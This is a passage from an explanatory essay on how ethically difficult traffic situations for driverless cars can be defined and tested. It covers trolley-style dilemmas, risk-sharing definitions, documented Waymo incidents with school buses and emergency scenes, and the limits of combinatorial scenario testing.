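# Specifying ethically difficult situations for driverless cars

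## What makes a traffic situation ethically difficult for a driverless car?

A driverless car drives itself without a human ready to take over. On most journeys it can protect its passengers, keep clear of everyone else and obey traffic law at the same time. A traffic situation is ethically difficult when the car cannot meet all its obligations to everyone affected, or must decide who bears a risk. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers mostly accept that such situations exist, but they disagree about which ones count, and engineers cannot write or test software for them until that is settled.

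The driving system is the hardware and software that perceives the road, predicts what other road users will do and chooses the car's path. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) take measurements, which software turns into a list of objects with positions and speeds, such as a van at the kerb and a cyclist doing 18 km/h. The list always contains some error, and it has gaps wherever something blocks the view. The software then predicts how each object will move over the next few seconds. The cyclist will probably ride straight on but might swing out around a pothole, so the software has to allow for both.

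Planning comes last. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel et al., 2022) describes how the planner works out a trajectory for roughly the next ten seconds and converts it into steering, braking and acceleration. The planner searches many trajectories for the best one. An acceptable trajectory must satisfy hard constraints, such as avoiding a collision. The planner also tries to minimize penalties for things like harsh braking. Ethical choices can be implicit in these penalties. If the penalty for delay is high and the penalty for closeness to cyclists is low, the car will squeeze past cyclists, even though nobody wrote a rule telling it to. In a system that learned to drive from recorded examples, the same trade-off may be spread across millions of parameters, and no engineer can point to it.

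Nobody yet builds a driving system for every road. Each system has an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its makers intend it to work. SAE International, an engineering body, defines "Level 4" vehicles as those that handle all the driving, including responding to their own failures, but only within such limits. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, classifies its cars as Level 4, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). A narrow domain keeps a car out of some situations, such as those in mountain tunnels, but a city taxi still has to deal with schools, parked vans and cyclists.

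### Trolleys and tunnels

Public discussion of these choices usually starts with the trolley problem. In 1967 the philosopher Philippa Foot imagined a runaway tram whose driver can only choose between two tracks. Five workmen are on the track ahead and one is on the branch line, and the tram will kill anyone on the track it takes. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who gave the problem its name, developed a version with a bystander at a switch. Most people approve of diverting the trolley, but most disapprove of pushing a heavy man off a footbridge to stop it, although that would also kill one person to save five.

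Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, uses "the trolley problem" for the question these pairs of cases raise, which is why it is permissible for some people, using some methods, to kill a smaller number to save a larger one, but not for others. Lawlor (2022) complains that writers on driverless cars often miss this and use the phrase for any unavoidable crash. The complaint is fair, and the distinction matters in practice because a manufacturer wants a verdict on a single situation, a trolley case, whereas philosophers working on the trolley problem look for a principle that explains verdicts across several.

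In 1996, Frances Kamm, another philosopher of the trolley problem, imagined a case closer to the manufacturer's position than Foot's. As Nyholm recounts it, someone must program a self-driving ambulance in advance either always to put speed first for dying patients, even if it hits pedestrians, or never to do so. The programmer sets a policy for every future trip, whereas Foot's tram driver makes a single decision on the spot.

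In 2014 the philosopher Jason Millar posed a dilemma about a driverless car, called the tunnel problem. The car is carrying a passenger along a single-lane mountain road towards a narrow tunnel when a child runs across the road, trips and blocks the entrance. The car can hit and kill the child, or swerve into the wall and kill the passenger. Millar asked how the car should react and who should decide. If engineers decide when they design the car, they make a life-or-death decision on the passenger's behalf, and Millar doubted that they had the moral authority to do so.

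A strict trolley case has to meet three conditions:

- a collision is imminent and unavoidable;
- the agent can still choose who suffers the harm;
- the outcome of each option is certain.

On a real road, the first two conditions are hard to meet together. A car with enough time and grip to choose what it hits can often stop, or at least lose most of its speed, while a car going too fast to stop may also be going too fast to steer. At low speed, Millar's wall might only injure a belted passenger while the car could still kill the child, so the choice is no longer one life against another. The third condition is even harder to meet, because a driving system has to estimate where people are and guess where they will go. A definition limited to strict trolley cases would leave engineers very little to specify. The definitions in use are broader, to varying degrees.

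### Three definitions

The narrowest account of an ethically difficult situation requires that some harm be unavoidable, but does not require that the outcome of each option be certain. *Ethical considerations and moral implications of autonomous vehicles and unavoidable collisions* (Robinson, Smyth and colleagues, 2021) gives an example. An oncoming human driver swerves into the driverless car's lane, and the car brakes but cannot stop in time. If it stays in its lane, it will be hit head-on, which may be the worst result for its own passenger. If it steers into the opposite lane, it risks hitting another oncoming vehicle, and if it steers towards the pavement, it risks hitting a pedestrian. Steering either way would endanger someone else who had no part in causing the crash.

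Robinson and colleagues argue that braking hard and staying in lane, a common answer to these situations, is itself a policy, which someone must be ready to defend when the obstacle ahead is a child and the alternative is a wall. They seem right that this policy needs a justification like any other, though it may still be the right one.

Defining ethically difficult situations by unavoidable harm matches the crashes people worry about. But it omits every situation in which the car could avoid a crash, even by awkward means. Whether harm is avoidable also depends on the car's tyres, brakes and software delay, so the same child on the same street could present an ethically difficult situation for one car but not for another.

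D'Amato and colleagues call a scenario exceptional when the duty of care conflicts with the traffic code, or when duties of care to different people conflict. The duty of care is the legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm other road users. In their example, a pedestrian steps into a two-lane road with a double yellow line down the middle. If the other lane is empty, the car can cross the line, miss the pedestrian and return to its lane. This breaks a traffic rule but hurts nobody, so a definition based on unavoidable harm would exclude this case. If another road user occupies the other lane, the same manoeuvre protects the pedestrian but endangers that road user. D'Amato and colleagues resolve both versions with a hierarchy of rules.

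On this view, whether a car faces a conflict depends partly on how the law is drafted. The Uniform Vehicle Code, the model for American state traffic laws, forbids stopping on a crosswalk except when a driver must do so to avoid conflict with other traffic. A car that stops for that reason breaks no law, so it faces no conflict under the definition. D'Amato and colleagues write of duties to "other road users", and it is unclear whether that phrase covers the passenger in Millar's car. The definition also leaves out choices between lawful actions. For example, if the law requires a gap of 1.5 m when overtaking a cyclist and the car could leave 2 m, the smaller gap is legal but leaves the cyclist with more of the risk.

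The widest definition of an ethically difficult situation includes any decision that distributes risk between road users. Krügel, a researcher in Ingolstadt, and co-authors argue that driverless cars do this in ordinary traffic, either explicitly or implicitly, and that a simple rule such as "hitting the brakes" does not remove the ethical question. Under this definition, ethically difficult decisions include where to drive in the lane between a lorry and a bicycle, how large a gap to accept in a left turn, and how fast to pass a row of parked cars.

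| Situation | Unavoidable harm | Conflict of obligations | Sharing of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millar's tunnel | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Oncoming driver swerves into the lane; no safe way out | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pedestrian steps out; the only escape crosses a double line into an empty lane | No | Yes | Yes |
| Car overtakes a cyclist with the smallest lawful gap | No | No | Yes |
| Car passes a parked van at a lawful and reasonable speed; nobody in sight | No | No | Yes |

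The last column shows both the reach and the weakness of the widest definition. If nearly every moment of driving qualifies, the definition doesn't help a test engineer decide which situations to test. It needs a threshold of risk or unfairness below which a decision counts as routine, and setting that threshold is also an ethical decision.

### A child behind a parked van

The definitions also disagree about when a difficult situation starts. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h along a street, with a van parked at the right-hand kerb and a cyclist riding alongside the car on its left. A child steps out from behind the van, 15 m ahead of the car. The driving system takes 0.5 s to detect the child and apply the brakes, and the car then slows at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road.

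At 50 km/h the car covers 13.9 m every second, so it travels 6.9 m before the brakes act. That leaves 8.1 m. The speed *v* at the end of a braking distance *d*, from a starting speed *u* and with deceleration *a*, follows from

*v*² = *u*² − 2*ad* = 13.9² − (2 × 8 × 8.1) ≈ 64,

which gives 8 m/s, or about 29 km/h. If the child is still in its path, the car strikes the child at that speed, roughly 1.2 s after the child came into view. Stopping would have taken 19 m. Steering left might save the child, but the cyclist is there. Even this is not a strict trolley case, because the child might jump back and the cyclist might manage to brake.

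If the car passes the van at 30 km/h instead, it travels 4.2 m during the delay and another 4.3 m while braking. It stops in about 8.5 m, with more than 6 m to spare, and the cyclist is not put at risk. On these assumptions, the car can stop in time if it is travelling below 12 m/s (43 km/h). Above that speed, somebody has to bear a risk of serious harm. The dilemma between child and cyclist therefore arose partly from an earlier choice of speed.

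The driving system had time to choose a lower speed. At 50 km/h, a ten-second plan covers about 140 m, so on a straight street it would include the van well before the child appeared. Driving a 50 m stretch at 30 km/h instead of 50 takes about 2.4 s longer, plus a little for slowing down and speeding up again. Doing this at every parked van would delay the passengers and the traffic behind to protect a child who is usually not there.

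The difficult situation begins when the child steps out if the test is unavoidable harm, but when the van comes into view if the test is sharing risk. A test based on conflicting obligations falls somewhere in between. The car's duties to the child and the cyclist conflict only once the child appears, but the Uniform Vehicle Code, as D'Amato and colleagues quote it, already requires a speed that is reasonable given "actual and potential hazards". A child hidden by a van is a potential hazard, so 50 km/h may have been too fast even if the signs allowed it.

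A very similar situation occurred in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. According to the NTSB, a nine-year-old got out of a car queuing near a school and crossed quickly between that car and a large SUV stopped in front of it. An empty Waymo taxi was approaching at 17 mph (27 km/h). The limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. The taxi braked but still hit the child, who reported minor injuries. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published these facts in March.

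Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car slowed to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo's own model estimates that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph. This comparison helps assess the braking, but it takes the situation, including the approach speed, as given. The approach is the subject of an inquiry by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. Its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) asks whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so near a school at drop-off time. As a rough estimate from the formula above, braking that slows a car from 17 mph to 6 mph would stop a car travelling at 15 mph in a slightly shorter distance. Approaching 2 mph slower may therefore have been enough to avoid the collision, though that alone does not put the car at fault.

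### The situation and the right response

Specifying the situation means describing it precisely enough to run in a simulator or on a test track. Engineers call this description a scenario. The scenario for the parked van would give the car's speed, the 15 m gap, the child's pace, the cyclist's position and the grip of the road. Specifying the response means stating what the driving system must do in that situation, so that a tester can judge its behaviour.

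People can agree on every number in the scenario and still disagree about how the car should respond. D'Amato and colleagues would have the car brake in its lane, because a swerve would endanger someone outside the original conflict. Someone who wanted to minimize total harm would first ask how severe the injuries from each impact would be, and might accept the swerve if the cyclist would probably suffer only a fall. Even engineers who agree that the car must not endanger the cyclist might disagree about how much distance it must keep.

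The way a scenario is described also affects how the car is judged. If the scenario begins when the child steps out, the car's speed of 50 km/h is a fixed input, and testers can't fault the car for it. Starting the scenario ten seconds earlier makes the speed part of the car's response. A 2020 expert report for the European Commission, which Robinson and colleagues quote, treats a car's behaviour in a dilemma as acceptable by default if the car followed the report's principles "during the full sequence that led to the crash".

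However, considering how a car drove before an emergency should not excuse what it does in the last second. D'Amato and colleagues point out that a car that helped create an emergency may lose the legal defence of necessity, which can excuse breaking a rule to prevent a greater harm, but should still put avoiding injury ahead of the traffic code. A specification for the parked van therefore needs separate requirements for the approach and the final 15 m, and a car could meet either while failing the other.

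## Do such situations occur often enough to matter?

Some critics argue that trolley cases almost never happen, and that if one did, the car could not predict how each option would turn out and might not even recognize the situation. They think the time engineers would spend writing and testing a requirement for the final 15 m would be better spent making the car better at detecting children.

A real crash illustrates the worry about recognition. In 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu et al., 2026) reports that the car's software detected the pedestrian about six seconds before the collision but kept changing its classification between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown", and that the car never planned a reasonable way to avoid the crash. A rule for choosing between victims would not have helped, because the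 software had not established that there was a person in front of the car.

### Rare for one driver, common for a fleet

*Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2014) replies to nine criticisms of research on this subject, several of which are versions of the rarity objection. In response to the claim that driverless cars will hardly ever crash, Goodall argues that even if every vehicle were a perfect driverless car, they would still encounter animals, pedestrians and cyclists. American drivers had 256,000 crashes with wildlife in 2000. Driverless cars will also share the road with human drivers for a long time, because replacing 90% of American vehicles would take about 30 years even if every new one were driverless.

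A car also can't avoid every position from which a crash might follow. For example, a human driver who approaches a stopped queue fast and moves into an empty turning lane at the last moment looks, until then, exactly like a driver about to hit the car in front. A driverless car that tried to dodge every such threat would be dodging constantly, which would itself be dangerous.

A dilemma that each driver is unlikely ever to face can still occur often across a whole country. If a certain kind of dilemma arose once in every 160 million km (100 million miles), someone who drives 20,000 km a year would expect to wait 8,000 years for one. But Americans drive 4.8 trillion km a year, by Goodall's figure. If driverless cars did all that driving, they would meet the dilemma 30,000 times a year, and a handful of companies would have decided in advance what happened each time. The weak point of this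 reply is that the rate is invented, and a much lower one would make the problem negligible.

Goodall answers the claim that ethically complex crashes are extremely unlikely by saying that driving always involves risk, and that risk always calls for ethical decisions. This is true on the widest definition of an ethically difficult situation, but a critic can accept it and still think trolley cases are a waste of time.

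Most of the other criticisms concern who should decide, or how. Goodall replies that a car that is not at fault should still protect people, including those who are at fault. Human drivers do make ethical choices, for example when they cross a yellow line to give a cyclist more room. A car that only obeyed the law would wait behind a fallen branch until someone removed it. If a car that only minimized damage had to hit one of two vehicles, it would hit the one with the better safety rating. Some critics expect a person in the car to take over, but highway designers allow drivers 7 to 14 seconds to react to something unusual at 100 km/h. The ninth criticism is that delaying a life-saving technology leads to deaths. Goodall considers this perhaps the strongest criticism, and it depends on how safe the cars are.

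### What an unreal case can show

Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, grants for the sake of argument that driverless cars will never meet a trolley case, but still defends the cases. Keeling compares them to the ideal gas law, which describes real gases well in a broad range of conditions even though it assumes particles without size, which no gas has. A trolley case is similarly artificial, since it reduces a choice to a few features so that people can see whether those features matter.

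Keeling, for example, uses such cases to test a claim by de Freitas, Anthony and Alvarez that a driver's main safety goal is to avoid harm. In one case, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If the driverless car brakes, the motorcyclist will hit and kill the pedestrians. If it accelerates into the motorcyclist, it will kill the rider but save the crowd. A car that cared only about the amount of harm would have to accelerate. Keeling thinks it may brake, so something else must count, presumably the difference between killing people and letting them die. Readers who share this intuition have learned something about what a car should take into account. The distinction helps less with the parked van, where the car itself would hit either the child or the cyclist.

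Keeling also has an answer on uncertainty. In the standard model of decisions under risk, the car considers several possible states of the world, ω₁ to ωₙ (the child steps out, or does not). It gives each state a probability *cr*(ωᵢ), and gives the outcome *xᵢ* of an action in that state a moral value *u*(*xᵢ*). The best-known rule is to choose the action with the highest total

Σ *cr*(ωᵢ) *u*(*xᵢ*).

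Designers need to know what *u* should measure even when the outcomes are uncertain, and trolley cases can help to settle that, although they have no bearing on the probabilities.

Some philosophers have written algorithms that take a trolley case as input and return the permitted actions. Keeling accepts that no real car could work this way. The algorithms need facts the car will not have, such as how many people the crash will involve and each person's chance of survival, and they assume explicit rules where engineers tend to rely on trained networks. In Keeling's view, trolley cases inform the people who design the car, so the car never has to recognize one, which answers the worry about detection.

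### Crosswalks and left turns

Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher who worked with engineers at Stanford, would put the effort into routine situations instead. In an article for The Conversation, he recalls being surprised that the engineers spent their meetings on how a car should approach a crosswalk. Any car moving faster than walking pace can hit a child who runs out at the last second, and nobody would accept cars limited to walking pace, so someone has to decide how much safety to trade for speed. The same decision arises with left turns and busy intersections.

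Each human driver decides by feel how one car approaches a crosswalk, whereas a software company decides for every crosswalk its cars will approach. Himmelreich writes that "algorithms become policy." A company that trained its cars to imitate people would still be making this decision, and the cars would copy people's faults. Researchers in Portland found, for example, that twice as many cars passed black pedestrians waiting to cross as passed white pedestrians, and that black pedestrians waited a third longer.

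In the parked-van example, slowing to 30 km/h delays the car by about 2.4 s and prevents a 29 km/h impact if a child steps out. If a child does so at one van in 100,000, slowing down for all of them adds 240,000 s, or about 67 hours, of delay for each impact prevented, and most people would think that well worth it. At one van in 100 million, the delay rises to more than seven years, and it is less obvious that the car should slow down.

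Setting the penalties in a planner means weighing a small chance of injury against a few seconds of everyone's time. Keeling's motorcyclist case does not help with this, because trolley cases compare lives with lives, although they may well show that killing differs from letting die. Himmelreich therefore seems right that most of the effort should go into mundane situations, even if Keeling is right that trolley cases have a use.

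### What developers write about

In *Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry*, Martinho, Herber and colleagues (2021) looked at which of these problems developers discuss. They found 86 business and technical reports from 29 of the 66 companies that held a Californian permit to test self-driving vehicles in June 2020. They read the reports for 21 ethical issues and then checked their reading with a keyword search. For comparison, they reviewed 238 academic articles, 195 of them theoretical.

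More than half of the articles referred to the trolley problem, but Martinho and colleagues found no trolley case in the company reports. The closest example came from Nuro, whose delivery vehicles carry no people. Nuro wrote that in an unavoidable collision, such a vehicle could put the safety of humans ahead of its contents. That choice is easy because the contents are only goods, such as groceries.

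Companies do discuss the child behind the parked car. Intel's Mobileye wrote that a car should adjust its speed near hidden pedestrians so that if a child emerged "there would be no accident", and General Motors described software that marks blocked areas as unknown and drives accordingly. No company addressed fairness, a notable gap if overtaking a cyclist means deciding who bears a risk.

Companies write these reports for investors, customers and regulators, so they may leave out trolley cases more for legal reasons than for engineering ones. California had also not yet issued any deployment permits in June 2020, and the companies were largely describing situations they expected to encounter.

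### What driverless cars have met on the road

Six years later, on 8 July, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers that it had identified a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'" Neither the letter nor the agency's press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, gives a count of incidents. The letter names no company, but according to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026), the target was unmistakably Waymo, which then had driverless operations in 11 American cities.

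Maxwell's *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (2026) describes a similar incident in November, when a Waymo car tried to get round highway patrol cars on a San Francisco freeway. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that a week later California ordered the company's cars off the state's freeways after what Waymo called "recent freeway construction zone encounters".

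The record on school buses is more detailed. Drivers in Texas must stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus displaying its stop signals. Austin's school district documented 19 violations by Waymo cars and Atlanta's public schools recorded six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 and reported that it had already updated every affected car by 17 November. But NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after that date, and in November 2026 it opened a new inquiry into whether the fix worked.

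Waymo responds that its cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week and that none of the incidents under review involved a collision, EVMagz reported. The company also says it has had no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the 25 cases without knowing how many stopped buses the cars met in Austin and Atlanta.

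The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one Austin case, from 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did.

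Nobody disputes what a car should do at a stopped school bus. Most of these incidents look like failures to recognize a situation or follow a plain rule, which better engineering could fix without any agreement about ethics. The January case, however, also involved a decision about risk. The car's software could not confidently identify what its sensors detected. Waiting would have delayed the traffic behind the car, while moving off might have endangered a child, and Waymo's procedure allowed a single remote answer to determine which it did.

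Emergency scenes can be harder, because a car that stops in front of an ambulance may protect everyone nearby but endanger a patient several streets away. If the car can make room only by crossing a red light, it faces the kind of conflict between duty of care and traffic code that D'Amato and colleagues describe.

### What crash rates leave out

Driverless cars do well on crash statistics, but those statistics can miss incidents such as passing a school bus or blocking an ambulance. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports that Waymo, when announcing the recall, said its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do, or about 92% fewer. If that figure is roughly right, Goodall's ninth criticism is a strong one, because slowing the deployment of these cars leaves more of the driving to people, who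 hit pedestrians more often.

Goodall replies that a falling total can hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. If human drivers killed 90 car occupants and 10 cyclists over some distance, and driverless cars killed 30 occupants and 15 cyclists over the same distance, total deaths would fall by more than half, but more cyclists would die. Waymo's figure suggests that risk is not being shifted from passengers to pedestrians, at least. Close calls are harder to judge because they leave no injuries to count. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarizes a CNN investigation that found close calls with both pedestrians and cyclists, as well as disruption to emergency services.

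Crash rates are also least informative about the rarest events. Goodall calculated that a driverless car would have to travel 482 million km (300 million miles) without a fatal crash for 99% confidence that it was safer than a human driver. If human drivers have *r* fatal crashes per kilometre, an equally dangerous car has a probability of *e*^(−*rn*) of travelling *n* kilometres without one. That probability falls to 1% when *rn* is about 4.6, so Goodall's distance corresponds to a human rate of one fatal crash per 105 million km.

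Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and were driving about two million more a week when NHTSA (2025) opened its first school-bus inquiry. A dilemma that arises once in 100 million miles would, on average, have occurred once by that July. Investigators could easily have missed it, because a crash report records what the car hit. Only the planner's logs could show whether it had rejected a path that endangered someone else.

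Crash rates also don't separate the car's own driving from the help it gets from people. Markey (2026), a US senator who investigated remote assistance, called the industry "deeply opaque about its reliance on human operators". A good safety record may therefore be partly due to remote staff, who also make mistakes, as the Austin case shows.

### How far the record goes

Regulators and investigators have documented driverless cars failing at stopped school buses and emergency scenes. They have also documented a child running out from behind a stopped vehicle in Santa Monica, where NHTSA noted a crossing guard, other children and several double-parked vehicles nearby. How a driverless car should approach a parked van is therefore a practical problem.

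We can safely infer that driverless cars constantly distribute risk among people in ordinary traffic, because their planners trade delay against closeness to other people, but the public record does not show how any company has chosen to balance the two. The inference that cars also face forced choices between two people, such as the child and the cyclist, is weaker. Parked vans, children and cyclists are all common, and the Santa Monica crash would have closely resembled the parked-van example if a cyclist had been alongside and the car had been moving faster. However, none of the incidents described here shows a car making such a choice.

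Strict trolley cases remain hypothetical because they require certainty about who will die, and a car that can mistake a pedestrian for a bicycle is far from able to predict that reliably.

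## Why can these situations not all be listed in advance?

Driverless cars distribute risk among road users in ordinary traffic, so an engineer might want to list every difficult situation a car could meet, agree on the right behaviour in each and check that the car complies. There are four objections to this plan. There may be too many combinations to work through. Cars may keep meeting situations that nobody thought to list. A detail that doesn't affect anyone's position or speed may change what the car ought to do. And ethical judgement may not be reducible to rules. These objections differ a good deal in strength, though people often treat them as one, and the last isn't strictly an objection to lists.

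### Counting the combinations

Suppose engineers describe a street scene by twelve features, each with four possible values. The kerb is hidden by a van, a bus or a hedge, or is in clear view. A child, an adult or a dog steps out, or nobody does. The car is travelling at 30, 40, 50 or 60 km/h. The other features include the weather, the light and the road surface. Together they make 4¹², or 16,777,216, scenarios. At a minute each, one simulator would need about 32 years to run them all.

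A thousand simulators would finish in under twelve days, so a rich company could manage twelve features. But each further feature multiplies the total by four, so with twenty features the same simulators would need about 2,100 years.

Testers of ordinary software met this problem decades ago, and they rarely try to run every possible test. In *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010) observe that one value, or two together, is usually enough to make a program fail. For example, a program might fail when pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300. In one NASA database system, single values triggered 67% of the failures, combinations of up to two values triggered 93%, and combinations of up to three triggered 98%. No failure in the systems NIST studied needed more than six values. A set of tests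 that includes every pair of values at least once should therefore catch most bugs.

Such a set is small because each test covers many pairs at once. Twelve features with four values each make 66 pairs of features, and each of those has 16 combinations of values, which gives 1,056 pairs of values to cover. A single scenario sets all twelve features, so it covers 66 of these pairs. NIST's software covers every pair among 15 four-valued features in 33 tests, and removing three of the features leaves a set that works for twelve. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (2019) gives 21 as the minimum for seven such features, and twelve features cannot need fewer tests than seven do. The smallest set for twelve features therefore has between 21 and 33 tests, which would take about half an hour to simulate.

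Larger combinations need more tests. The same crossing-out method covers every combination of three values among twelve features in 179 tests, and every combination of four in 940, which is still less than 16 hours of simulation. In general, the number of tests grows in proportion to *vᵗ* log *n*, where *n* is the number of features, *v* the number of values each can take and *t* the size of the combinations. Adding features therefore requires few extra tests, whereas raising *t* by one multiplies the number of tests by roughly *v*.

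Researchers already test driving systems this way. *ComOpT* (2021) describes a tool that fills in every pair of categories and so reaches "a relative form of completeness". *WM-Cov* (2026) scores a set of simulated scenarios partly by the pairs they cover, on the grounds that failures often come from interactions between context and behaviour.

Pairwise coverage has a gap, however, and the parked-van example falls into it. Take just three yes-or-no features:

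| Test | Van at the kerb | Child steps out | Cyclist alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

These four tests cover every pair, because any two columns contain all four combinations of yes and no. But the van, the child and the cyclist never appear together, so a car could pass all four tests without facing the dilemma. A different set of four tests (one with all three present, then one with each alone) would have included it, but a tester aiming only for pairwise coverage has no reason to prefer that set.

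Twelve features give 126,720 combinations of four values, and 33 tests can contain at most 16,335 of them, or 13%. The combination of van, child, cyclist and 50 km/h therefore has roughly a one-in-eight chance of appearing in the tests.

Pairwise tests mostly skip larger combinations of conditions, which matters more for dilemmas than for bugs. A few conditions are enough to lead a program into faulty code, but harm becomes unavoidable only when the conditions together rule out every way of avoiding it. For example, a car may be going too fast to stop in the short gap ahead, with a cyclist blocking the left and a van blocking the right. Dilemmas therefore tend to involve the larger combinations.

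Kuhn and colleagues warn that pairwise testing may miss 10% to 40% or more even of software bugs, which is too many for critical software. NIST's *Autonomous Systems* describes a fatal crash of a car under automated control that required a combination of four factors: a white truck, a brightly lit sky, and the truck's height and angle relative to the car. NIST recommends that tests of such systems cover combinations of five to seven values.

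That recommendation rests on the finding that failures involve no more than six factors, which NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* traces to studies made between 1999 and 2004. The programs studied included browsers, servers and medical devices. A neural network has no "if" statements of the kind that produce these bugs, so the same limit may not apply to it. Driving experiments by Klück and colleagues (2023) provide some encouraging evidence, since covering three values at a time exposed every type of fault on their list, which random testing did not always do. But a fault can always involve one more factor than the tests cover, so *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2019) combines this kind of coverage with other searches.

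The count also depends on how engineers divide up each feature. Kuhn and colleagues advise splitting a continuous quantity such as speed into groups whose values would all give the same test result. For the parked van, the natural boundary is the speed below which the car can stop in 15 m. This speed changes with the road surface, so no single division suits every surface. On a dry road, the boundary is 43 km/h. If a slippery surface halves the deceleration to 4 m/s², the boundary drops to 33 km/h, and 40 km/h moves from the safe group to the dangerous one.

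Still, engineers can deal with most of this by testing larger combinations of features and choosing boundaries carefully. There are too many scenarios to run them all, but engineers can cover the combinations that matter if they have listed the right features.

### What nobody put on the list

A tester can cover every combination of twelve features and report 100% coverage without learning anything about a thirteenth. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman asks whether a child in a yellow raincoat and red boots, surrounded by reflected red lights, is an edge case for a robotaxi. Few engineers would have thought to list the colour of a child's boots as a feature. Whether it matters depends on what the perception software learned from its training images, and the engineers may discover that only when the software fails.

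Goodall (2014) argues in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* that adding a rule for each new case is "a somewhat futile task" because vehicles will keep encountering freak accidents, novel situations and new road designs. Software updates add to the problem because they can change which features the car is sensitive to.

A narrow operational design domain keeps a car away from mountain tunnels and snow, but it doesn't limit what people may wear, carry, drop or ride on the streets where the car is allowed to drive.

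For most of the car's history, a human driver dealt with whatever the engineers had left out. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that industry safety standards concentrate on specifically identified hazards and carry over assumptions from human-supervised vehicles. In a set of slides, Koopman (2024) lists jobs that nobody is left to do once the driver is gone, including handling surprises and interpreting rules to "do the right thing".

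Engineers usually call these surprises the long tail. In a ranking of all traffic situations by frequency, a few kinds would account for nearly all driving. A very long list of rare kinds would follow, and together these may add up to a substantial risk.

How much a list can cover depends on the length of that tail. In two hypothetical cities, a car meets a situation it cannot handle once every 100,000 km. The first city has 20 kinds of these situations, each occurring once in 2 million km. The second has 200,000 kinds, each occurring once in 20 billion km. A fleet that drives 20 million km in either city will meet about 200 of these situations. In the first, it will have met each kind about ten times, and engineers can fix all 20. In the second, nearly all 200 will be of different kinds, and fixing every one removes about 0.1% of the problem. A fleet driving two million miles a week, as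 Waymo's did in mid-2025, would need more than 80 years to meet half the kinds in the second city.

*Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) raises the possibility that the real world contains too many different surprises for a company to make a car safe simply by driving it and fixing each failure.

Nobody knows which of the two cities real traffic resembles more. The failures regulators have documented so far look more like the first. Waymo's cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses, and NHTSA insisted that emergency scenes are not rare edge cases. Developers who blame the long tail for such incidents are making too easy an excuse. But regulators are more likely to notice incidents that recur, so the record is weak evidence of how many other kinds there are.

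A system that learns from examples also learns rare situations badly, even when they are on the list. Training adjusts a network in small steps, using a batch of examples to estimate the direction of each step. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) consider the case where only safety-critical examples carry useful information on average. If these make up a share *p* of all examples, then under some simplifying assumptions the variance of the estimate is at least 1/*p* times what it would be using those examples alone. For critical events that make up one example in a million, the variance is at least a million times larger. Liu and Feng add that existing methods for correcting such imbalances usually cope with ratios below 1,000 to 1, whereas in driving the ratio often exceeds a million to one. The problem also gets worse as cars improve, because a safer car produces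 fewer failures to learn from.

*Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) reaches a similar result by a different route. It considers a situation that makes up a share *p* of the training examples. After *T* examples, the useful signal about that situation has grown in proportion to *pT*. The common examples add noise, because a driver could often have done several acceptable things and the recording shows only one. This noise grows like √(*T*/*d*), where *d* is the dimension of the problem. The signal stands out only when *T* is at least about 1/(*dp*²), so a situation ten times as rare needs a hundred times as much data. The exact exponent is less trustworthy than the general finding that rarer situations need more data, because the derivation uses a deliberately simple network and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua are executives at Mobileye, which sells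 an alternative to the pure learning systems they criticize.

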